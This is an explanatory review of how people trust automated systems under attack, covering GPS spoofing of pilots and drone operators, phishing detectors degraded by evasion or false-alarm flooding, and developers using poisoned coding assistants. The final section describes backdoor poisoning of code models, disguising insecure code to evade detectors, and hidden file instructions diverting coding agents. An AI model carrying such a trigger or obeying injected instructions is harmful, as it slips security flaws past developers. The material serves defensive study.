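Pilots were more selective about what they trusted when the attack affected the instrument landing system, which uses one radio beam to guide the descent and another to keep the aircraft in line with the runway. The forged descent beam led towards the far end of the runway. Four pilots could see the runway well enough to land anyway, and the other 26 abandoned the approach. Of those 26, 25 would not have trusted the descent beam on a second attempt, but eight still used the alignment beam, which the attack had not affected.

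Pilots have also begun to distrust terrain warnings in real flights. According to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), a working group of flight professionals called the number of false alerts "astounding" and described a growing "normalization of risk". ICAO (2026), the United Nations' aviation agency, lists crews switching off terrain warning systems as one effect of interference. A commercial pilot told KEYT that crews sometimes have to silence the alarms. Some of this distrust is warranted, because the working group found that the warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once the GPS signal returns.

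Forged alarms therefore have much the same effect as a flood of alerts that leads people to ignore an intrusion detector. They also complicate the idea that users should trust the safeguard while questioning the output.

### Checking a drone's camera against the map

A drone operator can check a GPS position without an alarm. A team at Duke University tested this with 36 people who each supervised several simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions. A map showed each drone's GPS position, and a camera showed the ground actually below it. When an attack began, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course, and 10 to 20 seconds later the operator received an alert that someone might have hacked the drone. Seven of the 15 alerts were false.

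The operator then compared the camera picture with the map, for instance by looking for a distinctive road junction. If the two did not match, the right response was to override the drone and send it home. Operators did this while steering drones around hazards and counting road intersections at each target.

Without dedicated training in how to search, operators judged more than 80% of the alerts correctly in 65% of the sessions. Overall, they recognised 78% of the real attacks and dismissed 84% of the false alarms. If an alert counts as an output that the user can follow or reject, then *a* is 0.78 and *b* is 0.16, a wide gap. Operators still missed some attacks, and 12 participants lost at least one drone.

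The false detections would matter more outside the laboratory, where most alerts might be false. If only one alert in 20 were real, operators with the same skill would catch 39 of the 50 attacks in 1,000 alerts, but they would also recall 152 drones that were not under attack. About 80% of their recalls would be mistaken.

In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modelled how the operators worked and found two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to correct detection. The features operators compared may matter a little more than their strategy. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues analysed 641 location checks and found error rates of 15.0% when people compared road patterns, 20.4% when they compared terrain and 19.3% when they used landmarks.

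Every attack in the experiment came with an alert, so the experiment could not show whether operators would notice an attack that the automatic detector had missed. A careful attacker can avoid detection by pushing a drone off course in steps too small for the detector to flag. Elfar and colleagues therefore worked out when the system should request a check without an alert. They modelled the flight as a game in which the drone plans several moves without knowing how the attacker will alter them. They then used software to search for the route and check time that would give the best chance of avoiding hazards and judging the position correctly.

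An operator is more likely to judge correctly when the drone's supposed and true locations look different, so the software favours routes where the two are hard to confuse. In a simulated example, the accuracy the software could guarantee fell the longer the drone flew without a check. The drone also needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target under the worst possible attack. That is a considerable demand on an operator with other work to do, but if the checks are well timed, the operator doesn't have to watch the camera constantly.

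Operators who took longer over a check were more often wrong (r = −0.375). People naturally spend longer on difficult cases, so this does not mean that operators should hurry. In a separate test by Elfar and colleagues, participants judged which of two places was harder to mistake for a target. Those under tight time limits showed no clear preference and said they had not had time to look at both pictures. Participants with enough time more often chose the place on the route that the software rated safer.

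### Suspicion and team performance

Cause and difficulty are just as hard to separate in research on suspicion. Gay's 2017 dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, applied a theory that Bobko and colleagues proposed in 2014. The theory treats suspicion as a temporary state that combines uncertainty, a perception that someone may have malicious intent, and an active search for explanations.

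Low trust requires none of these. A pilot who knows that a fuel gauge is unreliable has little trust in it, but suspects nobody and has nothing to investigate. An operator who normally trusts a drone can become suspicious when it turns the wrong way, and may trust it again after finding an innocent explanation. By this definition, neither the student pilots in the spoofing study nor the pilots studied by Gontar and colleagues were suspicious. The student pilots were uncertain and looked for explanations, but they first thought of a fault. The pilots in Gontar and colleagues' study did not consider a cyberattack when they tried to solve the problem.

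In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) measured suspicion in 32 air force officers who each supervised an unmanned ground vehicle on eight simulated missions. An automated detector called Sentinel could report an attack, miss one or raise a false alarm. The researchers scored the officer and the machine as a team on how desirable the decision was and how quickly it was made. Greater suspicion was associated with worse team performance.

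When Sentinel missed an attack, the officers grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely, and the researchers classed 17.2% as less desirable and 21.9% as overreliance. When Sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable, and a false alert alone did not make officers more suspicious.

These results do not show that suspicion caused the poor performance. An attack without an alert gives an officer more reason to be suspicious and makes the right decision harder to find, so difficult missions could have produced both the suspicion and the bad scores. Slow responses also counted against the team, and a suspicious person takes time to look for more evidence. An officer who took an extra minute to correctly identify an attack could have scored worse on speed than one who did not notice it.

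Gay suggested that suspicion might affect performance through response time, but the evidence is inconsistent. The dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, taken literally, means that suspicious officers responded faster. The 2019 article found that they took longer when Sentinel missed an attack.

A better test would vary the difficulty of the mission separately from the attack. Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) planned such a test in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, with 12 drone missions. Each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert would occur three times, while terrain, battery power and other conditions varied separately. This could show how much of the link remains after accounting for difficulty. To test whether suspicion itself does harm, researchers would also have to raise it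 in only some operators, for example through a briefing before identical missions.

### What makes a check independent

The Duke operators did well because their camera's picture did not depend on GPS. The landing pilots could similarly use the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high regardless of what the radio beam indicates. In both cases, users could detect a false position without knowing how the attacker had falsified it, and having a reliable visual check mattered more than their general level of trust.

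A second instrument does not always provide this. Nine of the pilots who met the forged descent beam switched to an approach that used GPS, and an attacker who expected the switch could spoof GPS as well. A check is independent only if the attacker would have to do something extra to defeat it. The Sentinel that Kim and colleagues designed runs on a separate computer, which protects it if someone tampers with the ground station. But it uses data from the drone to judge whether an attack is under way, so false data could mislead it too.

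A way to check a position also has to be used. Without a warning, six of the ten pilots attacked in Gontar's study turned too early, although they could have consulted other beacons or descended below the cloud to see where they were. Checking has to be easy enough to be worth the effort, and users need a reason to check at the right moment. An alert can give them one even when it is often wrong, as it was for the Duke operators.

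The GPS receivers and collision alarms in these experiments follow rules that engineers wrote and do not learn from data. But spoofing resembles an evasion attack on a machine learning model, since both deceive an intact system through its input. A classifier's confidence score depends on the altered input, just as a GPS display depends on the forged signal, so neither gives the user an independent check. A second model may not help much either if it receives the same altered input and has learned from similar data.

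Position is unusually easy to check, because a drone is either above a particular road junction or it is not. Some uses of machine learning allow a similar check. For example, a reader can compare a summary with the original document. But when a lender has to act on a prediction that a borrower will default in three years, the lender can verify only the income and debts that went into the model, not the prediction.

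## Users of a phishing detector that is sometimes wrong

Phishing emails imitate a bank, an employer or a colleague to get the reader to hand over a password or money. A reader can check a suspicious email by phoning the supposed sender, or by typing the bank's address instead of clicking the link. Nobody has time to do that for every message, so people rely on a filter trained on past emails to pick out the ones that need checking.

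Because phishing filters make mistakes, most systems keep an email that looks only somewhat like phishing, add a warning and let the user decide, as Cau, Desolda and colleagues explain in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (2025). The user then depends on the detector both when acting on its warnings and when treating every other email as safe.

### What a warning and its absence are worth

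Suppose that 100 of 10,000 emails are phishing. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 legitimate emails. It gives 95 true warnings and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its warnings are right. In general, if *p* is the share of emails that are phishing, *r* the share of phishing that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate email that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged email is phishing is

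*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The chance that an unflagged email is phishing is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

| Detector | Warnings | Warnings that are right | Phishing emails missed | Chance that an unflagged email is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 590 | 16% | 5 | 0.05% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | about 145 | 66% | 5 | 0.05% |
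| Catches 50% after an evasion attack, wrongly flags 5% | 545 | 9% | 50 | 0.53% |

A detector that catches 95% of phishing emails is right in far fewer than 95% of its warnings. Legitimate emails outnumber phishing by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false warnings.

A warning that is right 16% of the time is still worth checking. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $500, as in the earlier example, checking pays whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.2%, and 16% is 80 times that. But a user who deleted every flagged email unread would lose 495 legitimate messages to stop 95 attacks. A warning is therefore a good reason to check an email, but not to delete it unread. Cutting false flags to 0.5% of legitimate email saves the user about 445 checks without letting any more phishing through.

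Before the attack, an unflagged email has a 0.05% chance of being phishing, which is too low to justify checking it. The evasion attack raises that chance tenfold to 0.5%, well above the 0.2% threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile, but the user would see little change. Someone who gets 50 emails a day would receive about 2.7 warnings a day instead of 3. Missed phishing emails would arrive every four days instead of every 40, but they would look like ordinary mail.

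### Learning how reliable a detector is

Users can learn a detector's reliability from a stated figure or from experience. Chen, Mishler and colleagues compared the two in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (2018), which reports two experiments where people judged emails with help from a phishing detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether they told participants what it was, whether participants received feedback, and how hard the emails were to judge. They measured trust subjectively and objectively. In an earlier account of this research, Chen, Proctor and Li's *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (2016), the subjective measure is a rating of the warning system and the objective one is whether people act on its warnings.

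Feedback improved trust calibration on both measures, while stating the detector's reliability raised only subjective trust. A company that advertises its filter's accuracy may therefore get higher trust ratings without changing what users do. After an attack, the advertised figure will also be wrong. The detector's actual reliability had a large effect on how well people did, although the benefit may depend on how difficult the emails are.

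In *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021) had 510 people each sort 20 emails online with a phishing detector that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Its errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. People agreed with the detector less often when it gave false alarms. They kept agreeing too often with an unreliable detector that missed phishing, though feedback reduced the problem. A miss gives users no reason to inspect the email, unlike a false alarm, which draws their attention to it.

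*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which is mainly about simulated phishing campaigns, reviews two other relevant experiments. In one, with 438 undergraduates, the accuracy of the warnings mattered more than any other feature. When warnings were more accurate, students heeded them more, caught more phishing, rejected fewer legitimate emails and felt less anxious. In the other, by Chen, Zahedi, Abbasi and Dobolyi, more accurate detectors of phishing websites led to better-calibrated trust. That trust predicted reliance on the detector, and people who relied on it more were better at avoiding phishing sites.

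These results support the idea that trust protects users while the detector works, but they don't show how quickly people would notice that a good detector had deteriorated. An unreliable detector in the 510-person experiment made about eight errors in 20 emails, and some participants learned of each error immediately. The user with 50 emails a day would encounter one missed phishing email in 40 days, and would learn from it only by recognising it or hearing about it from someone else.

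### How people respond to right and wrong warnings

Cau and colleagues tested warnings written by large language models. The researchers told 750 people that they were trying out a new email program for a fictional worker called Alice. Her inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. Clicking a link in either phishing email brought up a warning, and so did clicking a link in one legitimate email, to imitate a false alarm. Some warnings described a suspicious feature, such as a link that led somewhere other than its text suggested. Others were counterfactual, describing what would have made the email safe. Experts wrote one set of feature warnings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the other warnings.

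With the AI-written feature warnings, people clicked through 11.0% of the correct warnings and 14.1% of the false ones. With the counterfactual warnings, they clicked through 12.0% and 10.0%. If turning back counts as following a warning, people followed correct warnings at a rate (*a*) of about 0.88 or 0.89 and false ones at a rate (*b*) of about 0.86 or 0.90. The explanations did almost nothing to help people tell correct warnings from false ones.

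People who read counterfactual explanations clicked through the false warning less often, though the difference was not statistically significant. By the paper's own standard, more clicking is better when the warning is false, so this result runs against the abstract's claim that counterfactual explanations reduce false positives. Trust in the warning didn't help either. With Llama's feature warnings, the odds of clicking through the false one were less than half as high for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. That is one significant result among many tests, but it fits the idea that people who trust a warning follow it whether or not it is right.

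Participants had little reason to question the false warning. The email did contain the mismatched link that the warning described, although the email was not phishing. Participants also lost nothing by turning back, because the inbox was not theirs. An employee has more to lose by giving up on a genuine invoice or a message from a client, and would probably click through the warning more often.

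*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) also found that false alerts reduced clicks on links in a role-playing experiment. It suggests that the harm comes later, when people who have seen many false alerts start to ignore them.

More specific advice can improve people's judgement if it is accurate. Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, gave 489 people either generic advice or advice about the particular email, which was either perfect or contained the kind of errors automated tools make. Advice about the particular email worked better than generic advice, but errors in it could make people less accurate. In *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!* (2025), 150 people saw either generic warnings or AI-written ones that explained the signs of phishing. The explanations helped people identify phishing more accurately, even when there was no warning. What people learn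 from one warning can therefore protect them when the detector misses the next attack.

### Flooding a detector with false alarms

An attacker can make a phishing detector give so many false alarms that people ignore it, just as with an intrusion detector. The attacker first finds out which features trigger warnings, for instance by sending trial emails to an account that uses the same product, and then sends large numbers of harmless emails with those features. If the attacker adds 1,000 of these to the original 10,000 emails, the detector gives 1,590 warnings, and only 6% are correct.

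An attack that makes users ignore warnings can do as much damage as an evasion attack. If the detector flags a share *r* of phishing and users heed a share *h* of those correct warnings, a share *rh* of phishing is stopped. With *r* at 95% and *h* at 90%, that is about 86%. Halving either *r* or *h* reduces it to about 43%, but testing the detector alone would not reveal a drop in *h*.

A warning that is right 6% of the time is still worth checking, but people may ignore it because they have learned that nearly every warning is false, or because they have stopped noticing a message they see all the time, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation can set in even when the warnings are accurate. Cau and colleagues cite evidence that people habituate less to warnings that change their appearance, although neither browsers nor email programs use them. In several conditions of their own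 experiment, people who found the warning familiar had about two to three times the odds of clicking through it.

No participant in that experiment saw more than three warnings, too few to show the effect of frequent warnings. The pilots who heard false terrain alarms are a closer comparison. Most of those who obeyed the first alarm ignored the second or switched the system off. But a pilot who is sure of the aircraft's position can tell at once when a terrain alarm is false. Email users often never find out whether a warning was right, so their trust may fall more slowly.

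### Security analysts and AI triage

Large organisations employ analysts in security operations centres to sort through alerts and the suspicious emails that staff report. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, cite research that traces it to workload, organisational constraints and the cumulative effect of using many detection tools. They found little evidence on how analysts' trust develops as they work through a series of alerts.

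In one study, participants familiar with technical systems, not all of them professional analysts, handled a series of alerts with AI recommendations. People who saw the AI succeed early on often came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. People who saw misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the AI after it had improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, even when the quality of the alerts was the same.

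If early impressions last, an attacker could gain from many false alarms just after an organisation installs a new tool. But according to the paper, every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, so the study cannot show that early errors caused the scepticism. The sceptics and the believers probably differed in what they noticed or how they interpreted it.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, provides firmer evidence from Microsoft's trial of its own AI tool for sorting reported emails. The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with suspected phishing at the top of the queue. The third got the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it. The AI had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails, so Bono created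 errors by reversing some of its verdicts and substituting plausible reasons. Each queue contained one harmless email labeled as phishing and one phishing email labeled as harmless. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that 80% of the AI's phishing verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were right.

| The AI's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
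|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Phishing, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Seeing a harmless verdict made a large difference to the analysts' judgement, while seeing a phishing verdict made no significant difference. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts working alone missed 17%. For harmless verdicts, the gap between *a* and *b* was 0.40 with the AI and 0.48 without it, so the AI's verdicts made analysts agree with it more often but did not make them better at telling when it was right.

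The analysts had some reason to agree with the detector when it cleared an email. They earned four points for correctly identifying a phishing email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one, and speed also counted. If they knew only that 95% of cleared emails were harmless, they would earn 0.95 points on average by accepting the detector's verdict and 0.2 by rejecting it. But the emails themselves contained more evidence, which analysts without AI used to catch 83% of the same attacks.

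Bono proposes not showing analysts the emails the AI has cleared, as the product already does, because analysts mostly agree with the AI anyway. With those emails hidden, analysts found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as those working alone, at the real sample's phishing rate of about 12% and with an AI that made no mistakes. Even if the AI caught only 80% of phishing, the drop in the share caught was not statistically significant.

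An evasion attack could leave analysts who use the AI catching less phishing than analysts who work without it. Suppose the attack cuts the AI's catch rate to 50% and the analysts behave as they did in the trial. They confirm 88% of what the AI catches, so the team stops 44% of reported phishing if nobody reviews the emails the AI cleared. If analysts review those too, they find 54% of the misses and the total rises to 71%, which is still below the 79% that analysts caught without AI in the trial. All these figures may be too optimistic for a real attack, because Bono's planted misses were emails that the AI had originally recognised. Emails written to fool a detector may also be harder for people to spot, and Saka and colleagues point out that phishing that gets through filters is usually sophisticated.

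### Setting the threshold and grading the warnings

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the detector's warning threshold, but then it also misses more phishing. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false flags from 5% to 0.5% and the catch rate from 95% to 80%. The share of warnings that are correct rises from 16% to 62%, but the chance that an unflagged email is phishing also rises, from 0.05% to 0.20%, which is about the level at which checking every email becomes worthwhile. An organisation that responded to a flood of false alarms in this way would give the attacker some of the benefits of an evasion attack.

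Better information can reduce false alarms without this trade-off. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) reports that language models used alone often flag too much legitimate mail. Its system gives the model some of the user's past legitimate emails and up-to-date reports on the reputation of the links. The system is probably weakest against phishing sent from a regular contact's hijacked account, since the email would fit the user's history.

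With fewer false alarms, a security team that tracks the total number of warnings could also notice an evasion attack much sooner. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail, an attack that halves its catch rate reduces the number of warnings by only 8%, from 590 to 545. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, the same attack reduces the number by almost a third, from about 145 to 100.

Graded warnings distinguish strong suspicions from weak ones. Suppose the detector can divide its 590 warnings into 100 serious ones, of which 70 are right, and 490 mild ones, of which 25 are right. The serious warnings could interrupt the user and the mild ones could appear as a banner. Cau and colleagues cite several studies in which interrupting warnings worked much better than passive banners, which people often overlook. Interrupting users for only 100 emails should slow habituation. However, users may come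 to read a mild warning as permission to continue, and an attacker who can trigger serious warnings can still flood users with them. In interviews with 18 people for *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, the same design affected users differently, so a single scale is unlikely to suit everyone.

### Feedback and notices of weaker detection

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that giving users feedback works better than telling them the detector's accuracy. An organisation could tell users what happened to the emails they reported, and which emails delivered without a warning turned out to be phishing. The second kind of feedback matters more during an evasion attack, because users otherwise hear only about the detector's false alarms.

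*Breaking Bad Email Habits* reviews an experiment by Jensen and others in which rewards for reporting phishing increased both correct and mistaken reports, while punishments reduced both. Such incentives make people quicker or slower to suspect an email but do not teach them to tell phishing from legitimate email. During an evasion attack, though, the extra reports might be worth the extra work, since they may be the first sign that the detector is missing phishing emails.

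Users can respond to weaker detection only if someone finds out about it. One way to find out is for analysts to examine a random sample of the emails the AI has cleared, without seeing its verdict. Suppose 120 of 1,000 reported emails are phishing, and the AI never flags a legitimate one. If its catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, a sample of 100 cleared emails would contain an average of 6.4 phishing emails, up from 0.7. Analysts who caught 83% of them, as in the trial, would usually find none or one before the drop and about five after it.

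The team could then tell users that detection had weakened. If an unchecked phishing email costs $500, the 50 that the detector misses in the original example cost $25,000, while checking all 9,455 unflagged emails at $1 each costs $9,455. After a general notice, checking every unflagged email would be worth the cost in theory, but few people would keep it up for long. If the notice described the kind of email being missed, users would have far fewer to check. For example, if 45 of the missed emails pretended to be invoices, and 500 unflagged emails looked like invoices, users could prevent up to $22,500 of losses by spending $500 on checks.

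None of these experiments tested such a notice. It would need an end date, because a permanent notice would soon become as easy to ignore as any other warning. It should also appear in the email program itself, since an attacker could easily fake one sent by email.

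## Developers using a poisoned coding assistant

A developer who uses code from an AI assistant learns within seconds whether it works, whereas someone who fails to spot a phishing email may never find out. But working code can still be insecure. Poisoning attacks on coding assistants exploit this by making the assistant suggest code that works but has a security flaw that can let an attacker in.

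### Why working code hides the attack

Coding assistants learn from large collections of code, much of it from public sites where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant insecure examples there, or release a tampered model for others to download. The poisoned model suggests insecure code only when a request contains the attacker's trigger.

Code from a poisoned assistant can do what the developer asked and still be insecure. A database query may return the right records but also run commands that an attacker types into the search box, a flaw called SQL injection. An encryption function may encrypt and decrypt messages correctly but have its key written into the program, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. Developers usually test code with ordinary inputs, so they can miss flaws that matter only when someone sets out to exploit them. Developers who trust an assistant because its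 code runs would trust it just as much after it was poisoned, so that trust is unwarranted where security is concerned.

### What developers know about poisoning

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 238 people about code completion tools, which finish what a developer is typing, and code generation tools, which write code from a description in plain English. Nearly nine in ten respondents were students, though 83% had done paid programming work, and 95% had used at least one kind of tool.

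About 51% of respondents said they often or always trusted completion tools, but only 12% said the same about generation tools. Their reasons mostly concerned whether the code worked. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. Twenty others trusted completion tools because they believed the suggestions came from official documentation, although these tools can also learn from public code. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

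People who reported security experience trusted the tools more, perhaps because they expected to catch any mistakes. That confidence may be misplaced, since only 8.4% of respondents found the flaws in both pieces of insecure code in the survey.

### Thirty developers and three tasks

For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers who worked at three companies and had an average of ten years' programming experience. Each developer wrote one short program to encrypt social security numbers, one to look up student records in a database, and one to find the internet address of a website. Ten developers had a code-generation tool, ten had a code-completion tool, and ten had no assistant. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools and did not tell the participants.

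The table shows how many programs had each flaw and, in brackets, how many of those flaws came from a poisoned suggestion. One developer without an assistant did not complete the encryption task.

| Flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
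| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Attacker can run system commands | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

All ten users of the generation tool accepted at least one poisoned suggestion, as did seven of the ten users of the completion tool. The developers in the laboratory relied more on the generation tool, although survey respondents had said they trusted such tools less. The survey and the laboratory study involved different people, but this is another sign that how much people say they trust a tool poorly predicts how much they rely on it.

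The reported p-value for the difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005) is too low. The published test value matches a calculation that treats all 118 results as independent, although they came from only 30 people. The study also had no group using an unpoisoned version of the same assistant, so it cannot separate the harm from poisoning from the harm of using a fairly weak assistant, or measure how often developers accept good suggestions (*a*).

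In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an assistant left the program open to SQL injection, so the attack could hardly have made things worse. The attack did much more damage in tasks where developers would have found a safe answer on their own. Four of those without an assistant used the same web page, which had a secure encryption example. Eight avoided the system command flaw because they left a setting at its safe default without considering the alternative. Few of these developers made a deliberate security decision, but they relied on better sources than the poisoned assistant.

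### Why developers accepted the code

Most users of the generation tool skimmed the suggested code, ran it and submitted it once the output looked right. Four said they were not confident that they understood the code and checked only that it met the task's requirements.

Completion users were better protected because they usually searched the web first, so they often had their own answer before the tool made a suggestion. This protection could fail when they ran into errors. One developer had chosen a secure encryption method but accepted the tool's weak one while debugging an unrelated error. He also took the tool's fixed key because he expected it to be the right length.

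That developer worked in cybersecurity, as did 12 of the 30 participants. None of the eight security specialists who had an assistant used a secure key. In interviews afterwards, most knew about the security problems the tasks raised, but they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in time. The tasks were unrelated to their real jobs, which may have made them less careful, and some specialists knew little about encryption.

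Three users of the generation tool turned down some of its suggestions. One did not use the tool for the website address task because she thought seeing its code first would stop her from considering other solutions. Another repeatedly asked the tool for more secure code and edited the results. The third doubted that the tool worked and said he would otherwise have happily used its code. His distrust led him to reject some of the poisoned suggestions, but he then wrote a fixed key into the encryption program himself.

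### Insecure code without an attacker

An assistant can lead developers into insecure code even when nobody has tampered with it. In Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 47 people, mostly students, attempted security-related tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 did not. Those with the assistant wrote secure programs less often on four of the five tasks analysed:

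| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a database record | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for security classes, student status and programming experience, the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

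People with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. One participant was unsure about a property of an encryption key and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

Participants who wrote secure programs trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among those whose programs were insecure. On the signing task, the ratings were 1.0 and 3.53. But only four people with the assistant wrote a secure file program, and only one wrote a secure signing program.

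### Whether distrust protects

Even with more participants, this correlation would not show that distrust makes code safer. Someone who knows about security is more likely to spot a bad suggestion, fix it and think less of the assistant, so that knowledge could explain both the low trust and the secure code. Perry and colleagues found some support for this on the database task, where people without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs and those with it copied 6.7%. Participants also rated their trust after finishing the tasks, so catching a flaw may have lowered it.

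Distrust alone seems to do little to make developers check an assistant's code. In a laboratory study with 21 students, 14 said they did not trust security suggestions from AI assistants, but only two of the 21 checked every piece of code before using it (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026, *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*).

A stronger test would make some developers more suspicious and compare them with others doing the same task. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) reports a study close to this, with 76 freelancers. Most of them used an assistant that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way to protect stored passwords. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines improved awareness, but 32% of those told that the assistant's recommendations were insecure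 still accepted weak code, wrongly believing it safe. Developers can doubt a suggestion after a warning and still not know what a secure one looks like.

### Newer assistants and agents

The models in both early studies are long out of date. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Later user studies do not find that assistants clearly make code less secure.

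Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, gave 159 developers a web programming task with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The security of their code did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote significantly more secure code. With 53 people in each group, the study could detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a smaller one.

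Assistants have become much better at producing working programs, which is the quality developers notice. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals each completed one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, which connected a program to a Gmail account, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without. No program on either task was fully secure. This was a strict standard, since one missing precaution was enough to fail it, but the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Developers said they did not believe their solution was secure for only three of the 44 programs written with Copilot and eight of the 44 written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

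None of these three newer studies involved a poisoned model. A better assistant gives developers more reason to accept its suggestions without checking them, so poisoning it could do more damage than poisoning the weak model in the earlier experiment.

Coding agents go further by writing and editing whole files themselves. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini CLI agent. Many expressed doubts about AI-written code in the interviews, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. None mentioned security in their first request to the agent, even though they had just been discussing it.

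Only two of the 14 participants caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the agent's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent raised one he had not thought of. Years of experience did not reliably predict who would do well, though a sample of 14 is too small to be sure.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that coding agents lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. This removes the protection that the code-completion users in Oh's study had, because a developer who only reviews the result has no answer of their own to compare it with. Reviewers also have to catch more kinds of attack, since instructions hidden in a file can divert an agent even if its model hasn't been poisoned.

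### Checks that do not depend on trust

An automatic check costs almost nothing per suggestion, so developers can run it on everything, including code that looks fine.

Static analysis tools search code for known insecure patterns without running it. All the flaws Oh and colleagues planted are well known, so a good tool would probably have caught many of them, though the experiment did not test this. Such a tool is useful because an attacker has to do extra work to defeat it, but defeating it is possible. Schneier's *Subverting LLM Coders* reproduces the abstract of a paper on CodeBreaker, an attack that uses a language model to disguise insecure code so that it evades strong vulnerability detectors.

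These tools also miss undisguised flaws. When Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, it failed to detect the relevant mistakes in their secure-connection task, and they found no automated tool for the Gmail task. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues add in *Insecure by design?* that AI-written code can contain a familiar weakness in an unfamiliar form, which pattern matching may overlook. As with a phishing detector, the absence of a warning does not prove that the code is safe.

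Ordinary tests do not protect against this kind of poisoning. Every program in Oh's experiment except the one unfinished encryption program passed its functional tests. A developer can write a test that finds a flaw, for example by entering a database command in a name field, but has to know which attack to try.

Developers can also ask the assistant to review its own work. Mousavi and colleagues tried this with 38 of their participants' saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified connection security, and fixed 42% of the programs that failed to verify which server they had reached. For the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the flaws present in every program. A poisoned assistant is an unreliable reviewer of its own suggestions, although one of Oh's participants got safer code by asking repeatedly. A different model would be more independent,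 unless it had been trained on the same planted examples.

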